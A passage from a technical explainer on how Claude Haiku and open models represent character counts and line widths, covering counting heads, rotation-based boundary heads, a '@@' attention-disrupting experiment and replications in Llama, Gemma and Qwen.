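which is the character count $c$ stored as a length along a ray. The weights have to sum to 1, so this works for at most $1/\alpha$ tokens. With $\alpha = 0.05$ the limit is 20 tokens, or about 90 characters at Haiku's average of 4.5 characters per token.

A softmax makes it hard to keep $\alpha$ fixed. Suppose the line break's score is higher than every other token's by a constant, giving it $r$ times the weight of each. After $n$ other tokens, their total weight is $n/(r+n)$. For $r = 8$, the first token moves the output almost four times as far as the ninth does. Keeping the steps equal would require the scores to change with position.

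### What head L0H1 writes

The real heads start counting after a delay. L0H1 (layer 0, head 1) keeps its attention on the line break for about four tokens, then spreads it over the preceding four to eight tokens. With a fixed difference in scores, the line break would start losing weight at once, so the head's scores must also depend on position.

To find out what the head writes, Gurnee and colleagues computed

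$$M_{ct} = p_c^\top\, W_O W_V\, \bar e_t$$

for every count $c$ and token length $t$, with $\bar e_t$ the average embedding of tokens of that length. An entry of $M$ gives the amount by which full attention to such tokens would raise the score for count $c$. They added a column for the line break. The calculation suits layer 0 because its heads read the embeddings directly. For L0H1, it gives the following picture:

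| What L0H1 attends to | Counts it raises | Counts it lowers |
|---|---|---|
| Only the line break | 5–20 | 30–80 |
| Only tokens of average length | Around 40 | |
| Only tokens shorter than 4 characters | 10–35 | Above 40 |
| Only tokens of 5 characters or more | Above 40 | 10–35 |

The first row makes sense because attention on the line break means the line has at most about three tokens so far, or roughly 15 characters. Once no attention remains on the line break, the line must have about eight tokens, or 40 characters at five per token, including spaces. The last two rows correct that default. When the head divides its attention between the line break and the tokens, it writes a weighted average of the corresponding rows.

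The last line of the aluminum prompt is "element with atomic number 13, also called". If each word and the space before it form one token and the comma is another, the line through "with" has two tokens and 12 characters. At that point L0H1 still attends to the line break, so it raises counts of 5 to 20, a range that includes the true count. Through "called", the line has eight tokens and 42 characters, while the default estimate is 40. The eight tokens average 5.25 characters, so if the head spreads its attention over all of them, the correction pushes the estimate up. The last four average only 4, which is about where the correction changes sign. How much the correction helps therefore depends on how far back the head attends.

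Gurnee and colleagues give a general rule for such heads. If head $h$ attends to the line break for $s_h$ tokens and then spreads its attention over at most $r_h$ tokens, it writes a count near $4s_h$ at first and near $4(s_h+r_h)$ later, plus the correction for length. The 4 is roughly the length of a typical token. Most of these heads also give long tokens somewhat more attention than short ones.

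### How several heads cover the line

L0H1 is of little use late in a long line because its default count is 40 whether the line has 40 characters or 140, and its correction reflects only the last few tokens. Other layer-0 heads stop attending to the line break earlier or later, so each one's output changes most over a different stretch of the line. Plotted in the first three principal components of the count probes, the average output of each layer-0 head lies almost on a straight line, but the sum of the outputs is curved.

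A small example shows how straight outputs can add up to a bent path. Let three heads write along directions $u_1$, $u_2$ and $u_3$, with strengths $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$ that rise steadily from 0 to 1 over counts 0–50, 50–100 and 100–150. Outside its own range, each strength stays at 0 or 1. The sum is

$$\gamma(c) = f_1(c)\,u_1 + f_2(c)\,u_2 + f_3(c)\,u_3.$$

| Count | $f_1$ | $f_2$ | $f_3$ | Position |
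|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0$ |
| 50 | 1 | 0 | 0 | $u_1$ |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 0 | $u_1+u_2$ |
| 150 | 1 | 1 | 1 | $u_1+u_2+u_3$ |

Each head's output is a straight segment, but the path turns at 50, where the second head takes over from the first, and again at 100. If the three directions are perpendicular, the path spans three dimensions. If instead $u_3 = -u_1$, with $u_2$ perpendicular to both and all three of length 1, the path runs along three sides of a square, and its ends are one side apart. A curve that returns towards its start, as Haiku's does, can therefore come from heads whose individual outputs follow straight lines. Overlapping ranges, like those of the real heads, would round the corners.

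Five heads with exactly straight outputs can span at most five dimensions, but the count subspace after layer 2 has six, so something other than the five layer-0 heads must supply the rest.

Layer 1's heads also correct for token length, but the hidden states they read already contain layer 0's estimate of the count. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the token embeddings in the OV calculation with the layer-0 count probes and found that the heads' output depends on this earlier estimate too. The average outputs of these heads are curved, and adding them sharpens the count. Averaging several earlier estimates might cancel some of their errors, but neighbouring positions share most of their tokens, so their errors will tend to be similar.

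Not all models seem to build the count as early as Haiku does. In the open models T-Tech tested, the best layer for reading the count was never one of the first two. T-Tech and *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) both put it at layer 5 in Llama 3.1 8B. These models may start building the count later than Haiku, or refine it over more layers. Probes on whole hidden states can't distinguish these possibilities, but examining each head's output separately could.

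Some evidence from training also suggests that the curve comes from the attention weights. In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari trained a small transformer to predict line breaks at one fixed width. The counting curve appeared fairly abruptly, along with accurate line breaks and low-rank changes to the attention weights (changes confined to a few directions). Deleting the count subspace had no effect early in training but did increasing damage as the curve formed. Low-rank changes would be expected if each head learns to write a few directions, but they don't show which heads or directions matter.

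### Whether one head can bend its output

Gurnee and colleagues argue that, if the MLPs add nothing, Haiku needs several heads to produce a strongly curved representation of the count. Each head's output is a linear combination of its inputs, so the curvature of the inputs limits the curvature of the output. The researchers report that, after finding one head that compares the count with the line width, they used the same reasoning to predict correctly that there would be others.

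The OV map is linear, as the argument says, but the attention weights come from a softmax and can change non-linearly with the count, so the whole head is not a linear function of its inputs. Write $v_j = W_O W_V x_j$ for what the head would output if it attended only to position $j$. The actual output is a weighted average of the $v_j$, so it lies in their convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains them all. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), which studies the vision model DINO, uses this fact and extends it to several heads. Their combined output lies in the Minkowski sum of the hulls, the set of all points you can make by adding one point from each. For three segments in perpendicular directions, that set is a box, and the path in the example above follows three of its edges.

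If a head averages only two kinds of input, say a line break with output $v_N$ and ordinary tokens that all have output $v_T$, then

$$o = (1-a)\,v_N + a\,v_T.$$

The weight $a$ can depend on the count in any way. As the count changes, the output may speed up, stop or turn back, but it always stays on the segment between $v_N$ and $v_T$, so the argument holds in this case.

Three kinds of input are enough to break it. Let their outputs $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ be the corners of an equilateral triangle, and let their attention scores be $-t$, $0$ and $t$, where $t$ rises in proportion to the count. The weights are

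$$A = \frac{(e^{-t},\ 1,\ e^{t})}{e^{-t}+1+e^{t}}.$$

The output is close to $v_1$ when $t$ is very negative, at the centre of the triangle when $t=0$, and close to $v_3$ when $t$ is large. The product of the outer two weights equals the square of the middle one, which in an equilateral triangle puts every output on the same circle. As $t$ runs from $-\infty$ to $\infty$, the output traces exactly a third of that circle. The query needs only a straight-line representation of the count, and the three inputs being averaged never change, so the output's curvature does not come from a curve in the inputs.

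Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Attention Mechanism, Max-Affine Partition, and Universal Approximation* that a single softmax head with a linear layer before it can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded domain to any accuracy. The linear layer computes several scores, each a linear function of the input plus a constant. Different scores are highest in different regions of the input space, and a sharp softmax puts nearly all the attention on the highest one. The head then outputs a value stored for that region. With enough small regions, the stored values can closely follow any continuous curve.

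That construction differs from a layer-0 head in Haiku because its preceding linear layer can mix positions and supply stored constants, while the layer-0 head has to average whatever tokens the text contains. The construction also needs more regions for greater precision. *Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention* (2025) quantifies the benefit of extra heads for a related construction. One head approximates $n$ generalised versions of the ReLU function with an error on the order of $1/n$, and $H$ heads reduce it to $1/(nH)$. In this setting, one head could reach any desired precision by itself, but adding heads reduces the work each must do.

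Measurements also show that attention can bend a representation on its own. *Gating Enables Curvature* (2026) trained a model with one attention block on an artificial classification task and found small but non-zero curvature in its ordinary attention output. Multiplying the output by a gate, a factor that depends on the input, increased the curvature. The study measures how far the output departs from a linear response to small changes in the input. This is different from the curvature of a feature manifold, but it would be zero if the head were linear.

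So the general claim is too strong. A head's output is limited by the shape and size of the set of vectors it averages. If those vectors span $k$ dimensions, the output spans at most $k$, but within those dimensions it can be more curved than any curve in the inputs.

The claim still describes Haiku's layer 0 fairly well, because the heads there mainly shift attention from one line break to a mixture of tokens. Tokens vary in length, so each head has more than two kinds of input. But the plotted outputs are averages over many prompts. If the mix of short and long tokens is similar at most counts, the length corrections largely cancel, and the averages fall near a line segment even if the outputs for single tokens do not. Gurnee and colleagues also looked at individual prompts, where each head's output still appeared to use few directions.

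The inputs to layer 1 contain the layer-0 count, so they differ from position to position, and each head averages many kinds of vector. Gurnee and colleagues attribute the curvature of the layer-1 outputs to layer 0, but some of it could come from the changing attention weights, as in the triangle. To separate the two, one could replace the layer-0 count in the attended hidden states with its average, leave the attention weights unchanged, and measure how much curvature remains.

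### A string that disrupts the counting

If the counting heads start counting at the line break, drawing their attention away from it should disturb the prediction. Gurnee and colleagues examined the same heads on a wider range of text and found that attention shifts this way in git diffs, the format in which the programming tool Git lists changes to a file. In a diff, the string "@@" separates line numbers from the code that follows, so it can make sense to start counting after "@@" rather than at the line break. Some heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one attend to "@@" instead.

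The team then put "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the line length. The heads now attended to "@@" as well as to the previous line break. The insertion disrupted Haiku's prediction of a new line, which had a probability of 0.79 in the original prompt. The researchers call this a visual illusion, by analogy with drawings in which arrowheads make a line look longer or shorter than it is.

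To test whether any odd string would have the same effect, the researchers tried 180 two-character strings at the same positions, half of them one character repeated. Most lowered the probability of a line break only moderately and left it as the top prediction. Repeated and mixed pairs had about the same effect. A few strings lowered the probability much more, and most of those were code or delimiters, such as ">>", "}}" and "||". Strings that drew more attention away from the usual positions also tended to change the prediction more.

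This is useful evidence because the researchers predicted the effect from the heads' behaviour. But the link between attention and prediction is a correlation. Code delimiters may also make Haiku predict code, where line breaks follow other rules. Restoring the original attention weights while leaving "@@" in the prompt would show how much of the effect depends on where these heads attend.

Attention from one line break to the previous one measures the width of a finished line. Haiku's heads that compare this width with the character count respond when the width slightly exceeds the count. If "@@" makes the line seem much too narrow, these heads may not respond, which could explain why the line break becomes less likely. A simple subtraction would make the line break more likely, because there would seem to be even less room for "aluminum".

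A second version of the test gives clearer evidence about direction. Gurnee and colleagues asked Haiku directly which of two pieces of text was shorter, and inserting "@@" in one of them changed the answer, regardless of the order of the options. When the text after "@@" was longer than the alternative, Haiku chose the alternative as shorter, as expected if it measured the piece containing "@@" only from "@@" onwards.

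### How Haiku combines the widths of earlier lines

Haiku appears to measure the length of a finished line much as it counts characters in the current one, using several heads that each cover part of the range. The two sets of heads only partly overlap. Gurnee and colleagues suggest this is because the current token is itself a line break when Haiku measures a finished line, so the method of attending by default to the last line break needs some modification.

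"When Models Manipulate Manifolds" leaves open how Haiku turns the lengths of several lines into one limit. It might use the length of the longest line so far, or a moving average that gives recent lines more weight. The choice matters because most lines end short of the limit. When the Gettysburg Address is wrapped at 40 characters, the longest of the first three lines gives the correct limit of 40, while a plain average gives 37.7 and would break some lines too early unless Haiku corrected for the shortfall.

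A document whose width changes partway through would help distinguish the two. If the width dropped from 80 to 50, a model that relied on the longest line would keep expecting 80, while one that used a moving average would adjust over the next few lines. An increase from 50 to 80 would be less informative because both estimates would rise, with the longest line changing as soon as the first wide line ended.

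## How heads compare two curves by rotating one

After Haiku's first few layers, the current token carries the character count, and each line-break token carries the width of the line it ended. These numbers are at different positions, so comparing them requires attention, the only part of a transformer that moves information between positions. Gurnee and colleagues found "boundary heads," whose attention to the last line break depends on how far the count falls short of the width. They argue that the QK map rotates one curve so that it lines up with a shifted copy of the other.

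### What straight lines can't do

An attention score multiplies something read from the query's position by something read from the key's position. Suppose the model stores a count $i$ as $i\,u$ and a width $k$ as $k\,v$, with $u$ and $v$ fixed directions. Leaving out the constant $\sqrt{d_k}$, the score is

$$(i\,u)^\top W_Q^\top W_K\,(k\,v) = ik\,\big(u^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, v\big),$$

which is proportional to $ik$. A token with a count of 45 would give a line break of width 100 twice the score it gives one of width 50, although the line is nearly full only in the second case. For a fixed width, the score rises steadily from the start of the line and has no peak at $i=k$ or anywhere else.

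A score with a peak there is

$$-(i-k)^2 = (i^2,\ i,\ 1)\cdot(-1,\ 2k,\ -k^2).$$

To compute it, the head needs $i^2$ from one hidden state and $k^2$ from the other. No linear map can produce $i^2$ from points on a straight line, so the stored points have to lie on a curve, such as the parabola $(i, i^2)$.

Gurnee and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they argue that a one-dimensional code lets the head compute only the product. If each hidden state also contains a constant, the head can compute $i\cdot1 + 1\cdot(-k) = i-k$, which rises as the line fills up, whatever its width. A head could use this difference as a threshold, but the score would not peak at any particular difference, and it would still have the resolution problem of any long straight line. Since straight lines also allow some comparison, only measurements can show which method Haiku uses.

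### Shifting by rotating

On a circle, a peaked score takes no squaring. Put count $i$ at the angle $2\pi i/160$, so that each character is worth 2.25°, and put the widths on the same circle:

$$x_i = \big(\cos\tfrac{2\pi i}{160},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi i}{160}\big).$$

The dot product of two points on the circle is the cosine of the angle between them, so $x_i\cdot x_k$ is highest when $i=k$. To move the peak, the head turns every count forward by five characters, or 11.25°. If $R$ is the matrix for that rotation, then

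$$(Rx_i)\cdot x_k = \cos\frac{2\pi(k-i-5)}{160}.$$

The score is now highest when the width exceeds the count by 5. A rotation adds the same angle to each point, so one matrix works for every count. The head can therefore use the same weights to detect the end of a 50-character line and a 120-character line.

But the peak is too broad to be much use, because the score is still 0.71 twenty characters away from it. Adding circles with two and three times the frequency gives the six-dimensional curve $\gamma$ from earlier. The head rotates the three circles by 11.25°, 22.5° and 33.75°, which moves each of them by five characters, and adds up their scores. The total, divided by three so that its maximum is 1, falls to 0 twenty characters from the peak.

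The softmax increases the contrast further. The attention weights in this table assume that the head multiplies the normalised score by 8 and that all the other tokens together add as much to the softmax denominator as one token with a score of 4.

| Characters from the peak | Score, one frequency | Score, three frequencies | Attention, one frequency | Attention, three frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
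| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.02 |
| 40 | 0.00 | −0.33 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

The ringing in the curves also appears in the scores, so some widths far from the right one get slightly raised scores. Gurnee and colleagues think the softmax makes this harmless. In the example, a ring as high as 0.2 would get only 8% of the attention.

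Most curves can't slide along themselves this way. A linear map on six dimensions has only 36 entries, but sending each of 150 points to the next imposes about 900 equations, which have a solution only if the curve is regular enough. For the ringing example, where $n$ values lie on a circle, Gurnee and colleagues prove that a solution exists. In the full $n$ dimensions, the map that moves each coordinate into the next one's place also sends each value's vector to the next value's vector. This map leaves the similarity matrix unchanged, so it keeps each wave in its own plane and still works after the fast waves are removed.

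### The twist in Haiku

The Anthropic team came across the boundary heads in an attribution graph, which shows which dictionary features raised or lowered which others on one prompt. Several links ran from the previous line break to the prediction of a new one. The team split one head's attention score into contributions from pairs of features. The top feature on the key side represented a previous line length of 40 to 60 characters, and the top feature on the query side represented a current count of 35 to 50.

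The full comparison measures the cosine similarity between each of 150 probes trained for character count and each of 150 trained for line width. In the residual stream, the probe for count $i$ is most similar to the probe for width $k=i$, but the similarity never exceeds about 0.25. After the count probes pass through the boundary head's $W_Q$ and the width probes through its $W_K$, the highest similarities are close to 1 and occur where the width is slightly larger than the count. With a random head from the same layer, the similarities show almost no structure.

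The rise from 0.25 to 1 is striking, but we should interpret it carefully because Yao and colleagues' point about cosines measured inside a head applies here. I think attention weights are better evidence for the twist, because they don't depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. When Gurnee and colleagues measured how much attention each boundary head pays to the line break in wrapped text, it peaked at a particular distance from the end of the line, as they had predicted from the model's weights.

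The same head can work with separators other than single line breaks, such as double line breaks or the vertical bars in tables, because the QK map handles the offset and the OV map separately handles what the head copies.

### What the head rotates

The rotation happens in the queries and keys inside the head. The head multiplies a copy of the hidden state by $W_Q$, uses the result to compute scores, and discards it. The count curve in the residual stream doesn't change, so other heads can read it at the same time and shift their own copies by different amounts.

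$W_Q$ and $W_K$ are also not strictly rotations, because they map a large space to a small one and can stretch some directions and shrink others. Either curve can be described as the one that turns. The scores depend only on the dot products between queries and keys, so turning the counts forward by five characters gives the same scores as turning the widths back by five.

Larger counts are closer together on Haiku's curve, so a strict rotation would produce a larger offset, in characters, near the end of a long line than near the start. Gurnee and colleagues find the best-matching width for each count and report each head's average offset.

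A head's query and key matrices can reverse a relationship that is present in the residual stream, much as the boundary head's matrices create a close match between two curves that are barely aligned there. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, studied a head in the same model that attends to whatever doesn't belong in a group. They wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as cities of one country, though one of the five is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's token attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities have an average cosine similarity of +0.17. The head's queries for countries have an average cosine similarity of −0.47 with its keys for those countries' cities, and about zero with its keys for cities elsewhere.

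Luger and colleagues also give a reason not to name a head after one task. They found two other behaviours in one of the heads that measure line width when they examined it on a wide range of text. The tokenizer splits a year such as 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second piece to the first. It also attends from the end of a long word, such as "interpretability", to its beginning. The three behaviours form separate clusters in the head's queries, keys and outputs. The boundary heads may also have other uses that a test with wrapped text alone would miss.

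### Measuring a twist in another model

Anyone with access to a model's weights can repeat the measurement:

1. Wrap varied text at many widths. Collect hidden states just before the layer that contains the head, labelling ordinary tokens with their character count and line-break tokens with the width of the line they end.
2. Train one classifier for the counts and another for the widths, each with a weight vector for every value.
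3. Multiply the count vectors by the head's $W_Q$ and the width vectors by its $W_K$.
4. Compute the cosine similarity of every pair. A boundary head produces a diagonal band, and the distance of the band from $i=k$ is the head's offset.
5. Repeat this for the untransformed vectors and for other heads in the layer.

Three additions would make the result more reliable. One is to pass the average hidden states through the head as well, because a classifier's weights depend on the noise in the data, while the head acts on the hidden states. Another is to plot the dot products next to the cosines, because the head computes dot products. Finally, if the model rotates queries and keys according to their positions, the calculation has to include that rotation for a realistic distance. For example, at 4.5 characters per token, a token with a character count of 42 is about nine tokens past the line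 break.

It's practical to do this for every head in a model, as Bassi and Tomar did for several ordered variables in Gemma and Qwen models.

### Why one boundary head is not enough

A head that responds most strongly at one distance from the limit gives the same response at some shorter and longer distances. Gurnee and colleagues found that one of Haiku's boundary heads produces similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters remaining. Confusing the two would be a bad mistake for the aluminum prompt, because "aluminum" fits in 17 characters but not in 5.

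A second head with a different offset removes this ambiguity, because the two scores together distinguish distances that the first head scores equally. For example, if one head peaks at 11 characters remaining on the three-frequency curve and another peaks at 5, the first head's normalised score is 0.87 at both 5 and 17, while the second head's is 1 at 5 and 0.55 at 17.

Haiku has several sets of boundary heads at different layers, usually with about three heads per set and similar offsets from set to set. The heads in the set that Gurnee and colleagues examined most closely divide up the distances as follows:

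| Head | Characters remaining over which its output changes most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0–10 and 15–20 |
| 1 | 10–20 |
| 2 | 5–15 |

Each head's output stays close to a straight line, and the outputs add up to a curve, as with the layer-0 heads that build the character count. This curve lies in two dimensions, and distances are evenly spaced along it.

Gurnee and colleagues' appendix compares three boundary heads with different offsets. One matches each count with a larger width, one with an equal width, and one with a smaller width. The third could be useful because most lines end short of the limit. For example, the first line of the Gettysburg Address wrapped at 40 characters has only 34, so a later line can pass that width and still have room for a short word. The head could help in such cases, although nobody has tested whether that's what it does.

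To check that Haiku uses the two-dimensional curve, the team repeated their character-count experiments. Deleting the subspace greatly affected the loss only where the next token was a line break. Patching the number of characters remaining on the last token of the aluminum prompt changed the probability of a line break. The prompt has eight characters left, and "aluminum" needs ten with the space before it and the full stop after it, so the geometry also predicts where the answer should switch.

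This experiment tests a later step than patching the count does. Patching the count could affect line breaks by any route through the network, while patching the distance shows that Haiku responds to the result of the comparison. Both experiments patch a single prompt.

After a line ends, Haiku also uses the amount of space left over. If the line stops six characters short of the limit, the next word probably has at least six letters, because a shorter word and the space before it would have fitted. Gurnee and colleagues found a family of features that respond to the number of leftover characters, which can help Haiku predict the first word of the next line, such as "fathers" in the Gettysburg example.

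### Deciding whether the next word fits

Boundary-detecting features appear about a third of the way through the network and respond to the distance from the limit, whatever word comes next. Much later in the network, other features combine this distance with the length of the likely next word. The most influential feature in the attribution graph for the aluminum prompt is one of these. It activates when the next word would overrun the line, and its two strongest inputs are a feature for saying "aluminum" and a boundary-detecting feature. It raises the probability of a line break and lowers that of "aluminum". Haiku also has features that suppress the line break when the next word only just fits.

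The geometry of this step is simple. About 90% of the way through the network, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the hidden states for each number of characters remaining and for each length of the next token, from 1 to 15 in both cases. The two sets of averages lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces and bend only moderately. If we ignore the bend, we can write the characters remaining $r$ along a unit direction $a$ and the length $\ell$ along a perpendicular unit direction $b$. The hidden state then contains $h = r\,a + \ell\,b$, and

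$$(b-a)\cdot h = \ell - r.$$

A positive result means the word is too long. For "aluminum" with its space, $\ell=9$ and $r=8$, so the result is 1 and Haiku should break the line. For "tin", the result is −4. A plane separates the combinations that need a line break from those that don't, so the next layer can make the decision with a single weighted sum.

Perpendicular directions are convenient for this because an error in one number doesn't affect the reading of the other, but any two directions that don't lie on one line would work, with a different weighted sum. If both numbers lay along the same direction, the hidden state would contain only $r+\ell$, and a 9-character word with 8 characters left would look the same as an 8-character word with 9 left.

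This comparison needs no rotation because both numbers are in the same hidden state, where a weighted sum can subtract one from the other. Haiku could in principle have handled the line width the same way, by copying it to the current token and subtracting the count, but the team found the width only at the line-break tokens.

Gurnee and colleagues tested the plane that separates the averages on real tokens by using it to classify whether the next token should be a line break. It reached an AUC of 0.91, which means that a randomly chosen token that should precede a line break has a 91% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen one that should not. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. Some of the errors come from reducing the hidden state to three dimensions, and some from Haiku's own mistakes about the next word. The averages are also approximate, because the team labelled each token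 with the length of the word that actually followed, as if Haiku always predicted it correctly.

The result shows that the information is available in a convenient form. It is weaker evidence about what Haiku does with the hidden states than the experiments on the characters remaining, because the team didn't patch hidden states across the plane. Gurnee and colleagues also point out two gaps in the account. It uses the length of the next token, but a long word may take several tokens, and they could not see how Haiku handles such words. They also did not study cases where several words of different lengths are plausible.

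When several words could come next, Haiku would ideally move the probability of every word that doesn't fit to the line break and leave the rest alone. It doesn't seem to do this. When the researchers removed the line breaks from a prompt that stops at the end of a line, the predicted distribution of tokens was quite different. Some of the late features more crudely lower the probability of long tokens in general. Even if Haiku is wrong about which word comes next, the actual word still has to be short enough to fit.

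### Finding what a head reads without probes

Measuring the twist requires knowing both variables. A head's weights might give some clue to what it reads before anyone has guessed them. The singular value decomposition writes the QK map as a sum of simple parts,

$$W_Q^\top W_K = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s_{ij} \propto \sum_k \sigma_k\,(x_i\cdot u_k)(v_k\cdot x_j).$$

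The directions $u_k$ are perpendicular to one another, and so are the $v_k$. Each term measures how much of one direction is in the query's hidden state and how much of another is in the key's, and $\sigma_k$ sets the term's weight. If these singular vectors matched the model's features, you could tell from the head's weights alone which features it responds to.

Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, ask when this happens. They trained a small network to store 20 features in 10 dimensions, with a head that had to attend whenever one chosen feature was in the query and another was in the key. After training, the head had a single large singular value, and its two singular vectors pointed along the two chosen features. With 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 chosen pairs, singular vectors lined up with all 20 pairs. The researchers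 also prove that, for one pair, the singular vectors match the features exactly if the features spread evenly in all directions, and otherwise differ from them by a known correction. With features about as uneven as they appear to be in GPT-2, the average similarity between singular vectors and features stayed above 0.75.

The true features of a real model are unknown, so they tested a consequence. If a head attends to a token because of a few features, and those features match singular vectors, a few terms of the sum should account for the attention. In GPT-2 and Pythia-160M, on sentences where the model has to name the recipient of an object, most of the heads they studied needed only a few terms, typically one to four in Pythia. The largest contributions often came from directions with small singular values, so a few dominant directions alone don't explain the result. The result also disappeared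 when they randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values.

This method can find the plane of a rotated circle but not meaningful directions within it, because a pure rotation has two equal singular values and any two perpendicular directions in the plane can serve as its singular vectors. If the head weights three circles differently, the singular values come in three pairs, which could be a useful sign of a rotated curve. If it weights them equally, all six values are the same, and the decomposition returns only the six-dimensional subspace. Even when the pairs are clear, finding the offset requires working out where some of the counts and widths lie in the two subspaces.

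In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) use labelled examples but don't train probes. They average the matrix $qk^\top$ over pairs of queries and keys that match in some respect, subtract the average over pairs that don't match, and take the singular value decomposition of the difference. The number of large singular values estimates how many dimensions the head uses for that comparison. In a toy task, the estimate was right as long as the head had enough dimensions for everything it had to compare. When it had too few, the features overlapped and the estimate failed.

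Lee and colleagues then applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B. In the test most similar to counting, prompts put nine objects in lettered boxes and then asked which box held a particular object. Some heads find the right box partly by its place in the order. They usually compare places in a subspace of two or three dimensions, where the queries and keys for the same place line up. Swapping the keys' coordinates in that subspace moved some of the attention to another box, and also swapping the coordinates for the object's identity moved most of it. Swaps in random subspaces of the same size had a negligible effect.

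The same approach could find the offset of a boundary head. For each candidate offset, a researcher would treat a line break as a match if its width exceeds the count by that amount, then see which offset gives the largest difference in average score. This doesn't need 300 probe vectors, but the researcher still has to suspect that the head compares a count with a width.

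## Repeating the analysis on other models and variables

Only Anthropic can inspect Haiku's weights, so independent checks of this account have to use open models. By late 2026, researchers had found count curves and tiling features in several open models, and a pair of matched curves in one. They had also found models that add and compare numbers without using an attention head to rotate a curve.

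### Line breaking in open models

T-Tech first tested whether open models can break lines. On documents wrapped at 150 characters, it measured how often a model's top prediction at the end of a line contained a line break. It then fitted a linear probe for the character count at every layer, and ran PCA on the averaged activations at the layer where the probe did best.

| Model | Correct line breaks | Best probe $R^2$ | Layer of best probe | Variance in three components |
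|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12–20% across sizes | 0.363 | 6 | 78.8% |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 0.744 | 3 | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.724 | 6 | 97.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | not given | 0.791 | 5 | 97.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.852 | 5 | 95.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 64–75% across sizes | 0.491 | 18 | 98.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.9% | 0.868 | 11 | 93.9% |

The Gemma 2 models did best, getting 71 to 78% of line breaks right. Larger models were not always more accurate. GPT-2 XL, with about 1.5 billion parameters, got 19.7% right, while Pythia-410m got 63.8% with about a quarter as many parameters. T-Tech suspects that training data explains the difference. This is plausible because the skill depends on having seen fixed-width text, but the two model families also differ in other ways.

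Probe accuracy poorly predicts whether a model breaks lines well. The two Pythia models have similar probe scores, but the larger one gets nearly twice as many line breaks right. Gemma 3 4B has the second-lowest probe score but belongs to a family that breaks lines well. The smaller Pythia may represent its position in the line but fail to infer the line's width or to compare the two. T-Tech's results can't distinguish these possibilities, because T-Tech did not look for a representation of the width or analyse any attention heads.

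The counts are also much coarser than Haiku's. If every count from 1 to 150 is equally common, an $R^2$ of 0.868 corresponds to a typical error of about 16 characters, compared with about 4 for the linear regression on Haiku. The curves are simpler too. Three components capture 94 to 98% of the variance in every model but GPT-2, while it takes six to capture 95% for Haiku's curve. If bends in the curve help a model distinguish nearby counts, we would expect curves with fewer bends to give coarser counts. But the two teams used different text and layers, so the comparison is only suggestive.

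T-Tech's period of about 155 characters probably reflects the range of counts in the data. The period comes from the angle of the averages in the first two components, and a path that sweeps through one broad arc will give a period not far from its length, whatever the arc represents. PCA turns a random walk into the same kind of waves, and a walk of 150 steps would give a period of about 184. GPT-2's averages gave 177.

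Todd and colleagues also wrapped text at widths up to 300, which allows a direct test of whether the period of 155 is real. If it were, the curve would nearly finish its second turn by a count of 300. In Llama 3.1 8B, the averages don't make a second turn within the three dimensions they fitted. An ideal helix with that period explains 69% of the variance for counts of 20 to 150, but only 18% when the counts run to 300.

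The same study includes an intervention, which T-Tech's correlational work lacks. Todd and colleagues measured how many characters short of the limit a model's first predicted line break falls, after allowing for the next word. Deleting the top three components of the averages at layer 5 raised this error from 7.6 to 22.5 characters at a width of 150, while deleting three random dimensions had no effect. But deleting the three directions of their probes, which predict the count and its sine and cosine, had little effect at widths up to 150. The probes predicted the count well, but the model could evidently still get it from the remaining dimensions.

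They also tried to improve the model by improving the curve. They added a small set of trainable weights to layers 0 to 5 and trained them only to move the averages at layer 5 onto an ideal helix, without rewarding correct line breaks. The average error over all widths fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3. Ordinary training on the correct next tokens reduced it to 4.6.

Comparison with simpler targets weakens this support for the helix. Training the same weights to encode the count along a single direction gave an error of 7.9, and training them to space the averages evenly along a line gave 8.4. Most of the gain therefore comes from a more accurate count, whatever its shape. When Todd and colleagues copied only the improved helix coordinates back into the original model, the error fell no further than 12.9, so much of the benefit comes from changes elsewhere in the hidden state.

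Tiling has replicated better. T-Tech ranked the features in public dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-2 by how much their activity varied with the count. The top 20 in each model peaked at counts spread over nearly the whole line. For example, one Llama feature peaks near 62 and one Gemma feature near 69. In Llama and Gemma, projecting the averages onto the span of the selected features' directions left the curve almost unchanged. This is an easier test than the one Haiku's features passed, because a span can contain a curve even if the features' activities don't trace it.

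### Brackets, indentation, tables and number size

Character counts are one ordered quantity among many. Bassi and Tomar looked at bracket depth, the indentation of Python code, positions in tables, and the size of numbers (in effect, how many digits they have) in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3-4B. For every attention head, they multiplied the average hidden state for each value by $W_Q$ and measured how the arrangement of the averages changed:

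$$\text{twist} = 1 - \mathrm{corr}(d_{\text{resid}},\, d_Q).$$

Here $d_{\text{resid}}$ lists the distances between all pairs of averages in the residual stream, and $d_Q$ lists the same distances among the queries. Their ordinality score is the absolute rank correlation between the values and the positions of the queries along their first principal component. It is 1 if that component puts the values in perfect order. The highest twist scores in each model were:

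| Variable | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
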